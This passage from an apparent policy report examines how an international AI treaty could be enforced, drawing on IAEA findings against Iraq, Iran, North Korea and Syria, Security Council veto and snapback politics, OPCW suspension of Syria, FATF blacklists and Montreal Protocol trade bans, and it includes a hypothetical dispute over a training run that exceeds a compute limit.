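| Iran | Opposition group's press conference, August 2002 | September 2005 | 22–1–12 | 3 years 1 month |
| Iran (referral) | Same | February 2006 | 27–3–5 | 3 years 6 months |
| Syria | US intelligence, April 2008 | June 2011 | 17–6–11 | 3 years 2 months |
| Iran | Uranium particles at an undeclared site, November 2019 | June 2025 | 19–3–11 | 5 years 7 months |

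Findlay plots the votes of 1991, 1993, 2005 and 2011 and treats their falling support as strong evidence that the Board has become more political. His chart leaves out the votes of 2003 and 2006, which had 31 and 27 in favour, so the decline was less steady than it looks. The evidence before the Board also differed. Inspectors in Iraq had just found a secret weapons programme in a defeated country, while in Syria they had a few uranium particles from a site that the government had already cleared, so even a careful, apolitical board might have split over Syria.

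The five permanent members of the Security Council have become more divided over findings of non-compliance. All five sponsored the resolution against Iraq. China voted against the first finding on North Korea, and China and Russia both abstained on Iran in 2005. They supported Iran's referral in 2006, but voted against the findings on Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025.

Vote counts don't show all the pressure behind the votes. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, writes that one government recalled the Board's chair after its delegation abstained on a safeguards resolution. In another case, outside pressure stopped a draft non-compliance resolution before it came to a vote, according to *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (Rauf, 2024). He names neither country, so these claims are hard to check. If they are accurate, powerful states have pushed both for and against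 findings of non-compliance.

### How abstentions carry a finding

The finding against Syria passed with votes from only 17 of the Board's 35 members, because abstentions don't count. Six members voted against it, so seven votes in favour would have been enough if everyone else had abstained.

Other voting rules would have changed some of the results. The table applies them to the seven decisions on which the Board voted.

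| Rule | Decisions that would have failed |
|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast (the actual rule) | None |
| Two thirds of votes cast | None |
| Majority of all 35 members (18 votes) | Syria |
| Two thirds of all 35 members (24 votes) | Iran in 2005, Syria, Iran in 2025 |
| No votes against | All except North Korea in 2003 |

Governments might have voted differently under another rule. Some probably abstained because they knew the resolution would pass anyway, and a few might have voted yes if their votes had been needed. Even so, whether a treaty counts the votes cast or the whole membership has mattered more in these cases than whether it requires a simple majority or two thirds.

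For a safety body, it seems better to count only the votes cast. A small state that depends on American chips or Chinese loans may not dare to vote against its patron. Under this rule, it can abstain without protecting the accused, whereas abstaining would have the same effect as voting no if the required majority were a share of all members.

A finding carries less weight when it passes only because many members abstained. Syria could correctly say that most of the Board had not supported the finding against it. Requiring a minimum number of votes in favor, perhaps a third of all members, would prevent findings from passing with very few yes votes. On a Board of 35, the minimum would be 12, and every finding in the table that went to a vote received at least that many.

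### States that confessed

Romania and Libya suffered little from admitting their breaches. In 1992 Romania's new government asked for a special inspection after discovering that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The Board's chair thanked it for coming forward. Libya had spent more than a decade working on uranium enrichment and had acquired nuclear weapon designs. In both cases the Board found non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council only "for information purposes". It also commended Libya for its corrective steps. Goldschmidt sees Libya as proof that a referral doesn't have to lead to sanctions.

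South Korea also came forward in August 2004, telling the agency that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium without declaring it. Inspectors then learned of older experiments, including work on separating plutonium. South Korea cooperated, and the amounts were tiny. The Director-General called the failures "a matter of serious concern", but the Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council.

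The American government was divided. Some officials didn't want an ally treated like Iran, while John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested reporting South Korea. Others suspected he wanted a precedent to use against Iran. At the Board, the American ambassador argued that the violation wasn't worth reporting.

South Korea's confession was less complete than Romania's. Goldschmidt notes that South Korea had denied the plutonium experiments in 1999 and had refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. It still received milder treatment than Romania, which had disclosed a similarly tiny quantity of nuclear material and could blame a government that no longer existed.

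Egypt's case came to light when safeguards staff noticed in scientific publications that Egyptian researchers were using materials the country had never declared. Some of the work was up to 40 years old. ElBaradei, who is Egyptian, attributed the problem to neglect and poor oversight, and said there was no evidence of a weapons programme. Here too the Board accepted a critical report without making a finding of non-compliance.

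A good argument for leniency is that a government that expects punishment will keep quiet. The Board could have been both lenient and consistent by treating South Korea as it had treated Libya eight months earlier, when it found a breach, praised Libya's cooperation and informed the Security Council without asking for action. Because the Board made no finding against South Korea, Iran could complain that American allies were treated more leniently.

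### What delay cost and what it bought

The first non-compliance finding against Iran took 37 months, about 15 of them before ElBaradei reported breaches in November 2003 and 22 after. Inspectors kept making discoveries after his report, but it was no longer in doubt that Iran had hidden nuclear work. The Board was mostly waiting to see whether negotiations would succeed.

The wait had some benefits. Under agreements with France, Germany and Britain, Iran suspended much of its enrichment work for a while and let inspectors use wider powers, which revealed previously unknown activities. When the Board referred the case in February 2006, Iran withdrew those powers. North Korea had gone further in June 1994, leaving the agency after the Board suspended most of its technical assistance.

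Delay did more obvious damage in Syria, although the Board was not responsible for the first part of the delay. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. Seven months later, the United States gave the agency its evidence that the building was a reactor. Syria had cleared the site and built something else there before inspectors arrived in June 2008. It showed them no debris and refused a second visit. The Board took another three years to find Syria in non-compliance, and Syria kept inspectors from gathering better evidence in the meantime.

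In June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites. As in 2005, it put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran accused the agency of preparing the way. The attack must have taken far longer to plan than the resolution, but Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, and inspectors lost access to the bombed plants. In November 2025 the Board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its enriched uranium without delay. Inspectors had been able to check this information themselves five months earlier.

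These cases suggest that a body should expect to lose some access when it finds a state in breach, and should secure evidence first. Goldschmidt (2008) proposed a standing Security Council resolution and a temporary protocol to make up for the limits on the IAEA's powers in such cases. But a state willing to defy a finding may also defy the extra inspections.

### Facts, breach and consequences

A body that suspects a violation has to decide what happened, whether the rules were broken, and what should follow. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute combines these questions. It requires inspectors to determine "whether there is compliance", which is partly a legal question, and it requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council. In Iran's case, members who disagreed about what should follow spent two years avoiding a decision on whether Iran had broken the rules.

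The secretariat is the natural body to establish the facts. Its staff can take samples, compare them with years of records and test what governments tell them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) staff concluded that documents that appeared to show uranium sales from Niger were fake. The staff also face pressure from several sides at once. In 1997 the United States wanted the IAEA to keep more questions about Iraq open, while France, Russia and China wanted it to stop looking into the past. The secretariat refused both demands, whereas a board of ambassadors would have had to vote on the matter.

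Politics can also affect how officials report facts. In his November 2003 report, ElBaradei wrote that there was "no evidence" so far of a link between Iran's hidden work and a weapons programme. He seems to have meant that there was no proof, and the United States was furious. The secretariat was more precise in its 2008 report on Libya. It called a claim "consistent" with its findings when the available information supported it, and "not inconsistent" when there was too little information to confirm the claim but none that contradicted it. Published definitions like these make it harder for officials to favour one side through their choice of words.

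Deciding whether the facts amount to a breach is harder to delegate to a secretariat. Findlay wants the Board to keep this decision because governments will have to act on it and because hard cases need room for diplomacy. A secretariat that declared the United States in breach might soon lose some of its budget. But the Board's discretion also led it to treat Romania and South Korea differently, which no technical difference between the cases explains.

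A possible compromise is an objection rule for findings. The secretariat would say which rule it believed the state had broken and why, and the state would have time to answer. The finding would then stand unless a majority of the executive voted to reject it. If the secretariat had named South Korea under such a rule, rejecting the finding would have required 18 governments to say publicly that undeclared enrichment was not a breach. They would probably have preferred to accept the finding and argue for mild consequences. Consequences would need a separate vote with a higher threshold, since sanctions do little good if the states that must apply them are opposed.

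Such a rule would give the secretariat more power, so some governments would refuse to join. It would also make the choice of the Director-General more contentious. Drafters could limit these effects by having a standing panel of jurists decide the legal question and the secretariat establish only the facts.

### A disputed training run

Suppose an AI treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Electricity and chip records show that a company kept 1,600 advanced chips busy for three weeks, which is enough for about three times the limit. The company says it trained three separate models for a week each, all just under the limit. A rival government says it has an intercepted message showing that there was only one model.

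Inspectors can establish much of this. The saved files should show whether the second week of training started from the model that the first week produced. Whether continued training of the same model counts as one run is a legal question, which a good definition in the treaty would settle in advance. An AI treaty has an advantage over the IAEA's agreements here because its main limit is a number. It would still need a rule for uncertain measurements, such as an estimate between 0.9 and 1.2 times the limit.

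Time is the larger problem. The IAEA's fastest findings took about two months, long enough for the same chips to complete eight runs at the limit. If an order to preserve the records is already in effect, the timetable might look like this.

| Day | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors copy and seal the records | Secretariat |
| 10 | Report on what the chips computed, with margins of error | Secretariat |
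| 17 | Reply from the accused state | Accused state |
| 20 | Opinion on whether this was one run or three | Panel or secretariat |
| 27 | Finding stands unless a majority rejects it | Executive |
| After 27 | Separate vote on consequences | Executive |

Some of the evidence would be secret. Disclosing an intercepted message, for example, might reveal how a rival government spies, so it would be better to use the message only to tell inspectors where to look and to base the finding on what they confirm themselves. The IAEA did something similar with North Korea. Its own samples had already contradicted North Korea's declaration when, in February 1993, the Board was shown such intelligence for the first time: American satellite images of a suspected waste site. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed demanding a special inspection, but after seeing the images the Board adopted the demand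 unanimously.

The company's code and model are secret from the other governments but not from the accused. If those governments can't see the evidence, they may vote with their allies. Each government could send a cleared expert to read the evidence in a secure room at the data centre, without taking copies. Some states would have no suitable expert, so the body could keep a list of independent ones.

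The records might also have disappeared before anyone sealed them. A treaty that required proof of a forbidden run would then reward the company for deleting them. The IAEA's standard agreement avoids this problem by letting the Board act when the agency is unable to verify compliance. The agency used a milder version of this in 1981, when the Director-General told the Board that inspectors could no longer verify fuel use at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. He stressed that he wasn't alleging a breach, and both governments later accepted more safeguards. An AI treaty could require states to keep training records for, say, two years and treat missing records as a separate breach. It would need an exception for accidental losses, and inspectors would have to judge which claims of accident were genuine.

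The treaty should also specify how a finding ends. The IAEA has no set procedure for this, and Iraq had to wait until 2010, 19 years after the Board's finding, for a letter from the Director-General praising its cooperation. Inspectors can watch a state give up nuclear material, but a company that deletes a forbidden model in front of them may have kept a copy elsewhere, and they would have no reliable way to find out.

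## Referral to the UN Security Council and its limits

The IAEA can do little to punish a state it finds in breach. It can cut off technical help, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend the state's membership rights. The Security Council can do far more under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once it determines that there is a threat to peace, it can authorise force or order states to freeze assets, stop selling arms or ban trade in particular goods. Every UN member must carry out these orders, even if it never joined the treaty that the accused state broke, and this duty overrides its other treaty obligations.

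The main benefit of referral for an AI body would be reaching states that had not joined, because the Council could make the body's limits binding on them too. The Council did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to make it illegal to help terrorists and other non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

A referral doesn't oblige the Council to do anything, and the Council can act without one. But a referral adds an official finding by a specialist body, which is harder to dismiss than one government's accusation.

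### Nine votes and no permanent member against

The Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Procedural decisions, such as adopting an agenda, need any nine of the 15 votes. All other decisions need nine votes with no permanent member voting against. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, although the Charter's wording suggests otherwise.

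Two votes on Iran in 2026 show the difference between procedural and substantive decisions. In March, China and Russia objected to a meeting on Iran's nuclear programme, but the Council voted 11 to two to hold it, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. In September, the members split in the same way over whether to keep a panel of experts on Iran, and the proposal failed because it was not procedural and could therefore be vetoed.

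Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but mainly on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement and mostly involves recommendations. The drafters deliberately left out Chapter VII, which covers enforcement. At Yalta in February 1945, the American, Soviet and British leaders agreed that a great power should not be able to stop the Council from discussing its disputes, but should be able to block enforcement against itself. Such enforcement could have meant a world war, and neither Moscow nor the US Senate was likely to accept a Charter that allowed it. When smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference, the American senator Tom Connally, by his own account, tore up a draft of the Charter in front of them to show what removing the veto would do.

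An accused permanent member can therefore vote on sanctions against itself. Members have mostly ignored the duty to abstain even where it applies.

### What followed the referrals

| Referral | First new UN sanctions | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | None | – |
| North Korea, February 2003 | October 2006 | 3 years 8 months |
| Iran, February 2006 | December 2006 | 10 months |
| Syria, June 2011 | None | – |

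After the first North Korean referral, the Council only asked the country to reconsider leaving the NPT. After the second, it took no action for more than three years. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, so the test probably mattered more than the referral. China and Russia voted for those sanctions and for several tougher rounds up to 2017, but vetoed another round in 2022.

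In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions for 14 years. The panel's mandate needed renewing every year, so one veto was enough to end it. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026) notes that the panel's last report had documented Russia's own violations. The sanctions are still in force because they have no end date, and the United States could veto any attempt to lift them.

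The Council discussed Syria's case behind closed doors in July 2011 but adopted no resolution. Israel had bombed the suspected nuclear reactor four years earlier, and China's ambassador asked why members should talk about something that no longer existed. A government could make the same argument if one of its companies trained a forbidden model and then deleted it.

The Council moved faster on Iran. It first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and in December 2006 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which banned the supply of sensitive nuclear and missile technology. The resolution also set up a sanctions committee that must report every 90 days (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). By 2010 the Council had adopted three more rounds of sanctions. Iran kept installing centrifuges, but the sanctions probably helped bring it to the 2015 nuclear deal. It is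 hard to say how much they helped, because American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks did more economic damage.

### How the snapback turned the veto round

In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but they expected Russia or China to veto any new resolution. Resolution 2231 got around the veto by changing the question the Council would vote on.

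The procedure, known as the snapback, starts when a participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the resolution fails, through a veto or too few votes, the old sanctions return automatically. Russia and China cannot block their return because it requires no vote, but any permanent member can force it by vetoing the resolution.

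In August 2020, the United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's "snapback" procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran, two years after President Trump had withdrawn from the deal. Thirteen of the 15 Security Council members said the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council's president took no action.

France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, started the process in late August 2025, seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. On 19 September, only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted to continue sanctions relief, according to SGGP's *HĐBA LHQ bác bỏ nghị quyết ngăn tái áp đặt trừng phạt*. A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal to allow six more months also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York (midnight GMT).

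Both proposals fell five votes short, so nobody needed a veto. But the default still decided the outcome. Nine members voted against continuing the relief, which would have been enough votes to restore sanctions through an ordinary resolution, but Russia and China could have vetoed it.

Russia and China have refused to accept the result, and no court has settled the question. They argue that the United States broke the deal by leaving it, that the three European governments also violated it and so lost the right to start the process, and that all the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Britain answers, in United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, that the three governments followed the procedure and that six earlier resolutions bind every UN member again.

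China and Russia couldn't stop the UN sanctions on Iran from returning, but they have stopped the UN from monitoring them. All 15 Security Council members must agree on who chairs the Council's committees, so the revived Iran committee has no chair. By September 2026 it had not met in the year since its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Pakistan complained that the dispute was also holding up the chairs of other committees. China and Russia rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed for the monitoring panel, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). On 17 September they vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which expired before the panel had any members.

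Eight days before that veto, the IAEA's Board had voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. When the Council took up the case on 27 October, IAEA Director-General Rafael Grossi said his inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. They could not verify Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, as Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports. Iran's envoy replied that the Council's role had ended a year earlier. He also complained that the "main aggressor" against his country was a permanent member, according to El Balad's *إيران*. He meant the United States, which had bombed Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. Iran repeated its legal argument in a letter of 2 December, which Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) quotes.

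A reversed vote can restore sanctions but can't make governments apply them. In June 2026 eight states, including the United States, Britain and France, called on all UN members to apply the restored sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*. Resolution 2231 could have prevented part of the problem by having the sanctions committee's chair and experts take office automatically when the sanctions returned. The resolution also had an advantage that an AI treaty would lack, because it restored sanctions that Russia and China had already voted for between 2006 and 2010.

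### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council, itself included, could veto punishment for breaking international rules on atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working.

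Most of the Baruch Plan came from an American expert report that had not mentioned the veto. Dean Acheson, who had overseen that report at the State Department, thought Baruch was wrong to add a ban on vetoing punishment for violations, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with a treaty to ban and destroy atomic weapons, and he rejected any change to the veto. Most UN members at the time were friendly to the United States. A Council without vetoes could therefore have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but it would have been very unlikely to punish the United States. Baruch's plan would also have opened Soviet territory to inspectors and stopped the Soviet bomb programme while the Americans still had their bombs.

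At the end of 1946 the Commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the Council's approval of the Commission's work, and the next year it tested its first atomic bomb. The veto clause was probably only one of the reasons the plan failed, since Moscow also had good reason to refuse the inspections and the timetable.

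Baruch's clause would have applied equally to every state, but it was acceptable only to a state that expected to be in the majority. Neither of today's leading AI powers can count on being in the majority, so accepting such a clause would be a much larger risk for them than it was for Baruch. The United States lost the General Assembly's 117–2 vote on the AI scientific panel, and only three other states voted with China to keep Iran's sanctions relief.

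### Which states a referral could reach

Both leading producing states are permanent members of the Council, so after a referral either could veto binding measures against itself or another state. The table shows which permanent members would be likely to veto sanctions for a breach of an AI treaty.

| State in breach | Likely veto |
|---|---|
| United States, China, Russia, Britain or France | The state itself |
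| Netherlands, Japan or South Korea | United States |
| UAE | United States, if American companies run the data centre |
| Close partner of China or Russia | China or Russia |
| State without a protector on the Council | None |

A referral can be relied on only against the states in the last row, and few of them could train a frontier model today. But referrals could matter more if the United States and China agreed on limits, because both would then want to stop third countries from overtaking them. Until 2017, all five permanent members similarly wanted to stop North Korea's nuclear weapons program. The Council could order every state, including those outside the treaty, to stop supplying the offender with AI chips.

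Even if all five permanent members supported sanctions, they would need the votes of at least four of the ten elected members, so seven elected members could block the sanctions by abstaining. This gives smaller states some influence over how the great powers enforce their own agreement, although elected members have seldom acted together in this way.

Time is a more practical difficulty, since a training run may take only a week and the wait in Iran's case was ten months. The Council's procedure doesn't require such delays. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, and it imposed a trade embargo four days later. The Council can act that quickly when its permanent members agree, but a safety body shouldn't rely on a referral to stop a run already under way.

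The Council would also have to accept that an AI breach threatens peace. The Charter doesn't define such a threat, so members have wide discretion. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France has argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. An accused government would presumably call the breach a matter of domestic regulation.

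### The Council's meetings on AI in 2026

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, France convened the first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, lists the speakers as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

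Their requests were fairly modest, and states could agree to all of them without a Chapter VII order. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

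The permanent members disagreed more. At this meeting, Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, ruled out global control of AI. He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to take place between governments and proceed by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

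According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms but also attacked major powers that seek "digital hegemony". France urged states to write common rules within the UN. Britain wanted a single set of global principles and planned to put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Given these positions, the United States would probably veto a binding resolution on frontier AI, and Russia might too.

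Some Security Council members doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. According to a commentary in IPS Journal, many of them said its work should not intrude on other UN agencies that deal with AI.

The debate on 24 November was broader and further from enforcement. Latvia's president chaired it, and representatives of 85 states attended, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). The subject was conflict in an age of rapid technological change, so frontier AI was one topic among several, including drones, battlefield targeting and disinformation. Xinhua reports that Secretary-General Guterres told the Council that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. Those countries could also veto any attempt to hold them to it.

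### Ways round the veto

The most direct solution would be to extend the duty to abstain to Chapter VII. This would limit the permanent members' veto, but it requires a Charter amendment, which any of the five can block by refusing to ratify it.

Pierre Goldschmidt's proposed standing resolution would need no amendment. The Council would decide in advance, without naming any country, that a state the IAEA finds in non-compliance must give inspectors much wider access. If that duty applied automatically, no permanent member could veto its application to a particular state. The resolution would also be hard to repeal, because any permanent member could veto the repeal.

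Governments may find it easier to accept a rule before they know whom it will hurt, as they did when the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540. But the Council hasn't adopted Goldschmidt's proposal in 18 years. With AI, the permanent members already know that the United States and China are the most likely targets, so either country would probably demand an exemption or veto the resolution. An automatic penalty would also lead the accused state's allies to try harder to block a finding against it in the safety body's executive.

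An AI treaty could try a version of the snapback that lets the United States and China enforce the treaty against each other. Suppose the Council banned sales of advanced AI chips but exempted states that kept to the treaty. If the safety body found a state in breach, its exemption would end after 30 days unless the Council voted to extend it. The United States could veto an extension for China, and China could veto one for the United States, so neither could use its own veto to keep its exemption. China would rightly see this as lopsided, though, because American companies design most of the chips and China would lose more by being cut off. Both countries would also have to vote for the original ban.

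Another approach is to ask permanent members to limit their use of the veto. France and Mexico launched a declaration in 2015 asking them not to use it in cases of mass atrocity, and more than 120 states support a similar code of conduct. Britain and France have signed the code, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Neither the declaration nor the code covers arms control. The United States and China could separately promise not to veto measures that follow a safety body's finding, but the promise would not constrain them until the first serious case, when they would be most tempted to break it.

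Since 2022, the General Assembly has met after every veto so that the state responsible can explain its decision. This did not stop Russia from using its veto in 2024, or Russia and China from using theirs in September 2026.

The Assembly can also take up a matter that a veto has blocked. Under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace, any nine members of the Council, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session at 24 hours' notice. The Assembly can then recommend sanctions or the use of force, normally by a two-thirds majority of those voting. But states are free to ignore a recommendation. Russia did not comply when the Assembly demanded in March 2022, by 141 votes to five, that it withdraw from Ukraine.

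The procedure worked better in 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Both countries withdrew within two months, largely because the United States refused to help Britain support the pound until they left. A recommendation to stop selling AI chips to an offender would similarly depend on the countries that make the chips, and it would be hardest to apply if the offender were the United States.

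## Measures available without the Security Council

A veto in the Security Council doesn't stop a treaty body from acting under its own rules. After Russia used its veto to end an investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) started another investigation and eventually suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

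### Suspending a member's rights

Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 and promised to give up its chemical weapons, but its forces kept using them. In 2015 the OPCW and the UN set up a joint team to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, as The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* recounts.

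Eleven governments then requested a special session of the OPCW's plenary, where Russia has no veto. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), the plenary rejected five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. It then told the secretariat to identify the attackers, although Syria voted against the decision.

In April 2020 the secretariat's new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and any others it still had, and to fill the gaps in its 2013 declaration. Syria did none of this, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office, as set out in OPCW's *Addressing the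 Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021).

| | 2018, identifying attackers | 2021, suspending Syria |
|---|---|---|
| For | 82 | 87 |
| Against | 24 | 15 |
| Abstaining | 27 | 34 |
| Votes needed (two thirds of yes and no votes) | 71 | 68 |
| Votes needed if abstentions had counted | 89 | 91 |

SIPRI counts 26 abstentions in 2018, which would lower the last figure in that column to 88. Both decisions passed only because the OPCW ignores abstentions. Russia's side shrank between the two votes. According to The Trench's lists, only ten of the 24 states that voted no in 2018 did so again in 2021. Eight of the others abstained, including India and South Africa.

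The suspension took little away from Syria. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, points out that Syria remained a member, kept all its duties, and could still attend meetings and submit documents. The suspension also did not make Assad's government cooperate. OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by that government, a period that includes the suspension.

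Cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites, where dozens of chemical bombs and rockets were found, and the Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, as AP (2026) reports. The prospect of regaining those rights may have encouraged the new government a little, but the government also wanted to repair relations with the West, so it would probably have cooperated anyway.

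Syria's rights were hard to restore because the 2021 decision required it to complete every measure first. By Abdulghany's account, 19 of 26 issues were still open in late June 2026. In November 2025, the Conference had relaxed the requirement by letting the Council restore the rights on the basis of progress so far. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this sets no precedent. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by allowing the body to restore rights in stages.

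Losing a vote would probably not worry the United States much either. It stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, in 2011, lost its vote there in 2013, and left in 2018. It rejoined in 2023, partly because American officials thought China had gained influence in its absence, but announced in 2025 that it would leave again. This suggests that suspension would hurt the United States or China mainly if the other kept its vote, particularly in a body that could order inspections of both. The plenary would also need a two-thirds majority to suspend a state with far more allies and trading partners than Syria had.

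### Blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist finance. It has no founding treaty and can't fine anyone, but governments work hard to stay off its lists.

Experts from other countries first assess a country's laws and how well they work in practice. If the results are poor, the country normally gets a year to improve. FATF's plenary, which has about 40 members, can then put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The worst cases go on a blacklist, which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to make their banks take extra care with blacklisted countries and, in some cases, to restrict dealings with them.

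FATF decides by consensus, but one member's objection doesn't seem enough to prevent a listing. According to press reports from February 2018, China, Turkey and the Gulf states at first resisted putting Pakistan on the grey list, but China and the Gulf states dropped their objections and Turkey couldn't stop the listing alone.

Most of the pressure comes from banks, which have to make costly checks on business with a listed country and may prefer to avoid that business. IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital flows into an emerging or developing country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

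FATF has been gentler with the United States. In 2016 its assessors criticised the American authorities because they could not quickly find out who owned shell companies, but the country stayed off both lists. Congress later required companies to name their owners, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies. International banks can drop their customers in Myanmar at little cost, but they cannot cut off the United States because they need to deal in dollars.

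### Trade bans

The text of the Montreal Protocol bans trade in CFCs with non-members, so nobody has to vote to impose the ban. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They later also stopped buying non-members' refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. A non-member could be exempt if the members agreed that it was keeping to the protocol's limits. Every state had joined by 2009, though money and extra time for developing countries also encouraged states to join.

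The members considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They concluded in 1993 that this wasn't feasible, because a customs officer can't tell from a circuit board how it was cleaned.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban applied only to countries outside the treaty, so its members had to find another way to deal with Russia, which admitted in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time. They restricted its CFC exports over its objections, while donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. This is an encouraging precedent because Russia is a permanent member of the Security Council. But Russia was short of money and had no great interest in making CFCs, whereas the United States and China have ample money and a strong interest in developing AI.

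Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade bans to enforce AI safety standards. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies, by checking whether their regulators apply minimum safety standards. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those states.

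Sanctions are usually weakened because each government would like the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a state should have to write the trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. Having domestic regulators deal with the companies should reassure states that fear for their trade secrets.

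The default matters in votes on certificates, as it does in votes on inspections. If a certificate expires unless two thirds of the board renew it, slightly more than a third of the board can end a state's certification. If it lasts until two thirds withdraw it, the same number can keep a state certified even when it ignores the standards. Trager and colleagues want frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society on the board, so drafters would also have to decide whether the experts should vote on such a political question.

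The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not reach a secret military project. The import ban could work for a chatbot or a robot that runs on a known model. But, as with circuit boards, it would be hard to apply to products that show no trace of how they were made. Inspecting a car, for example, would not reveal which model helped to design it.

### Chips and cloud access

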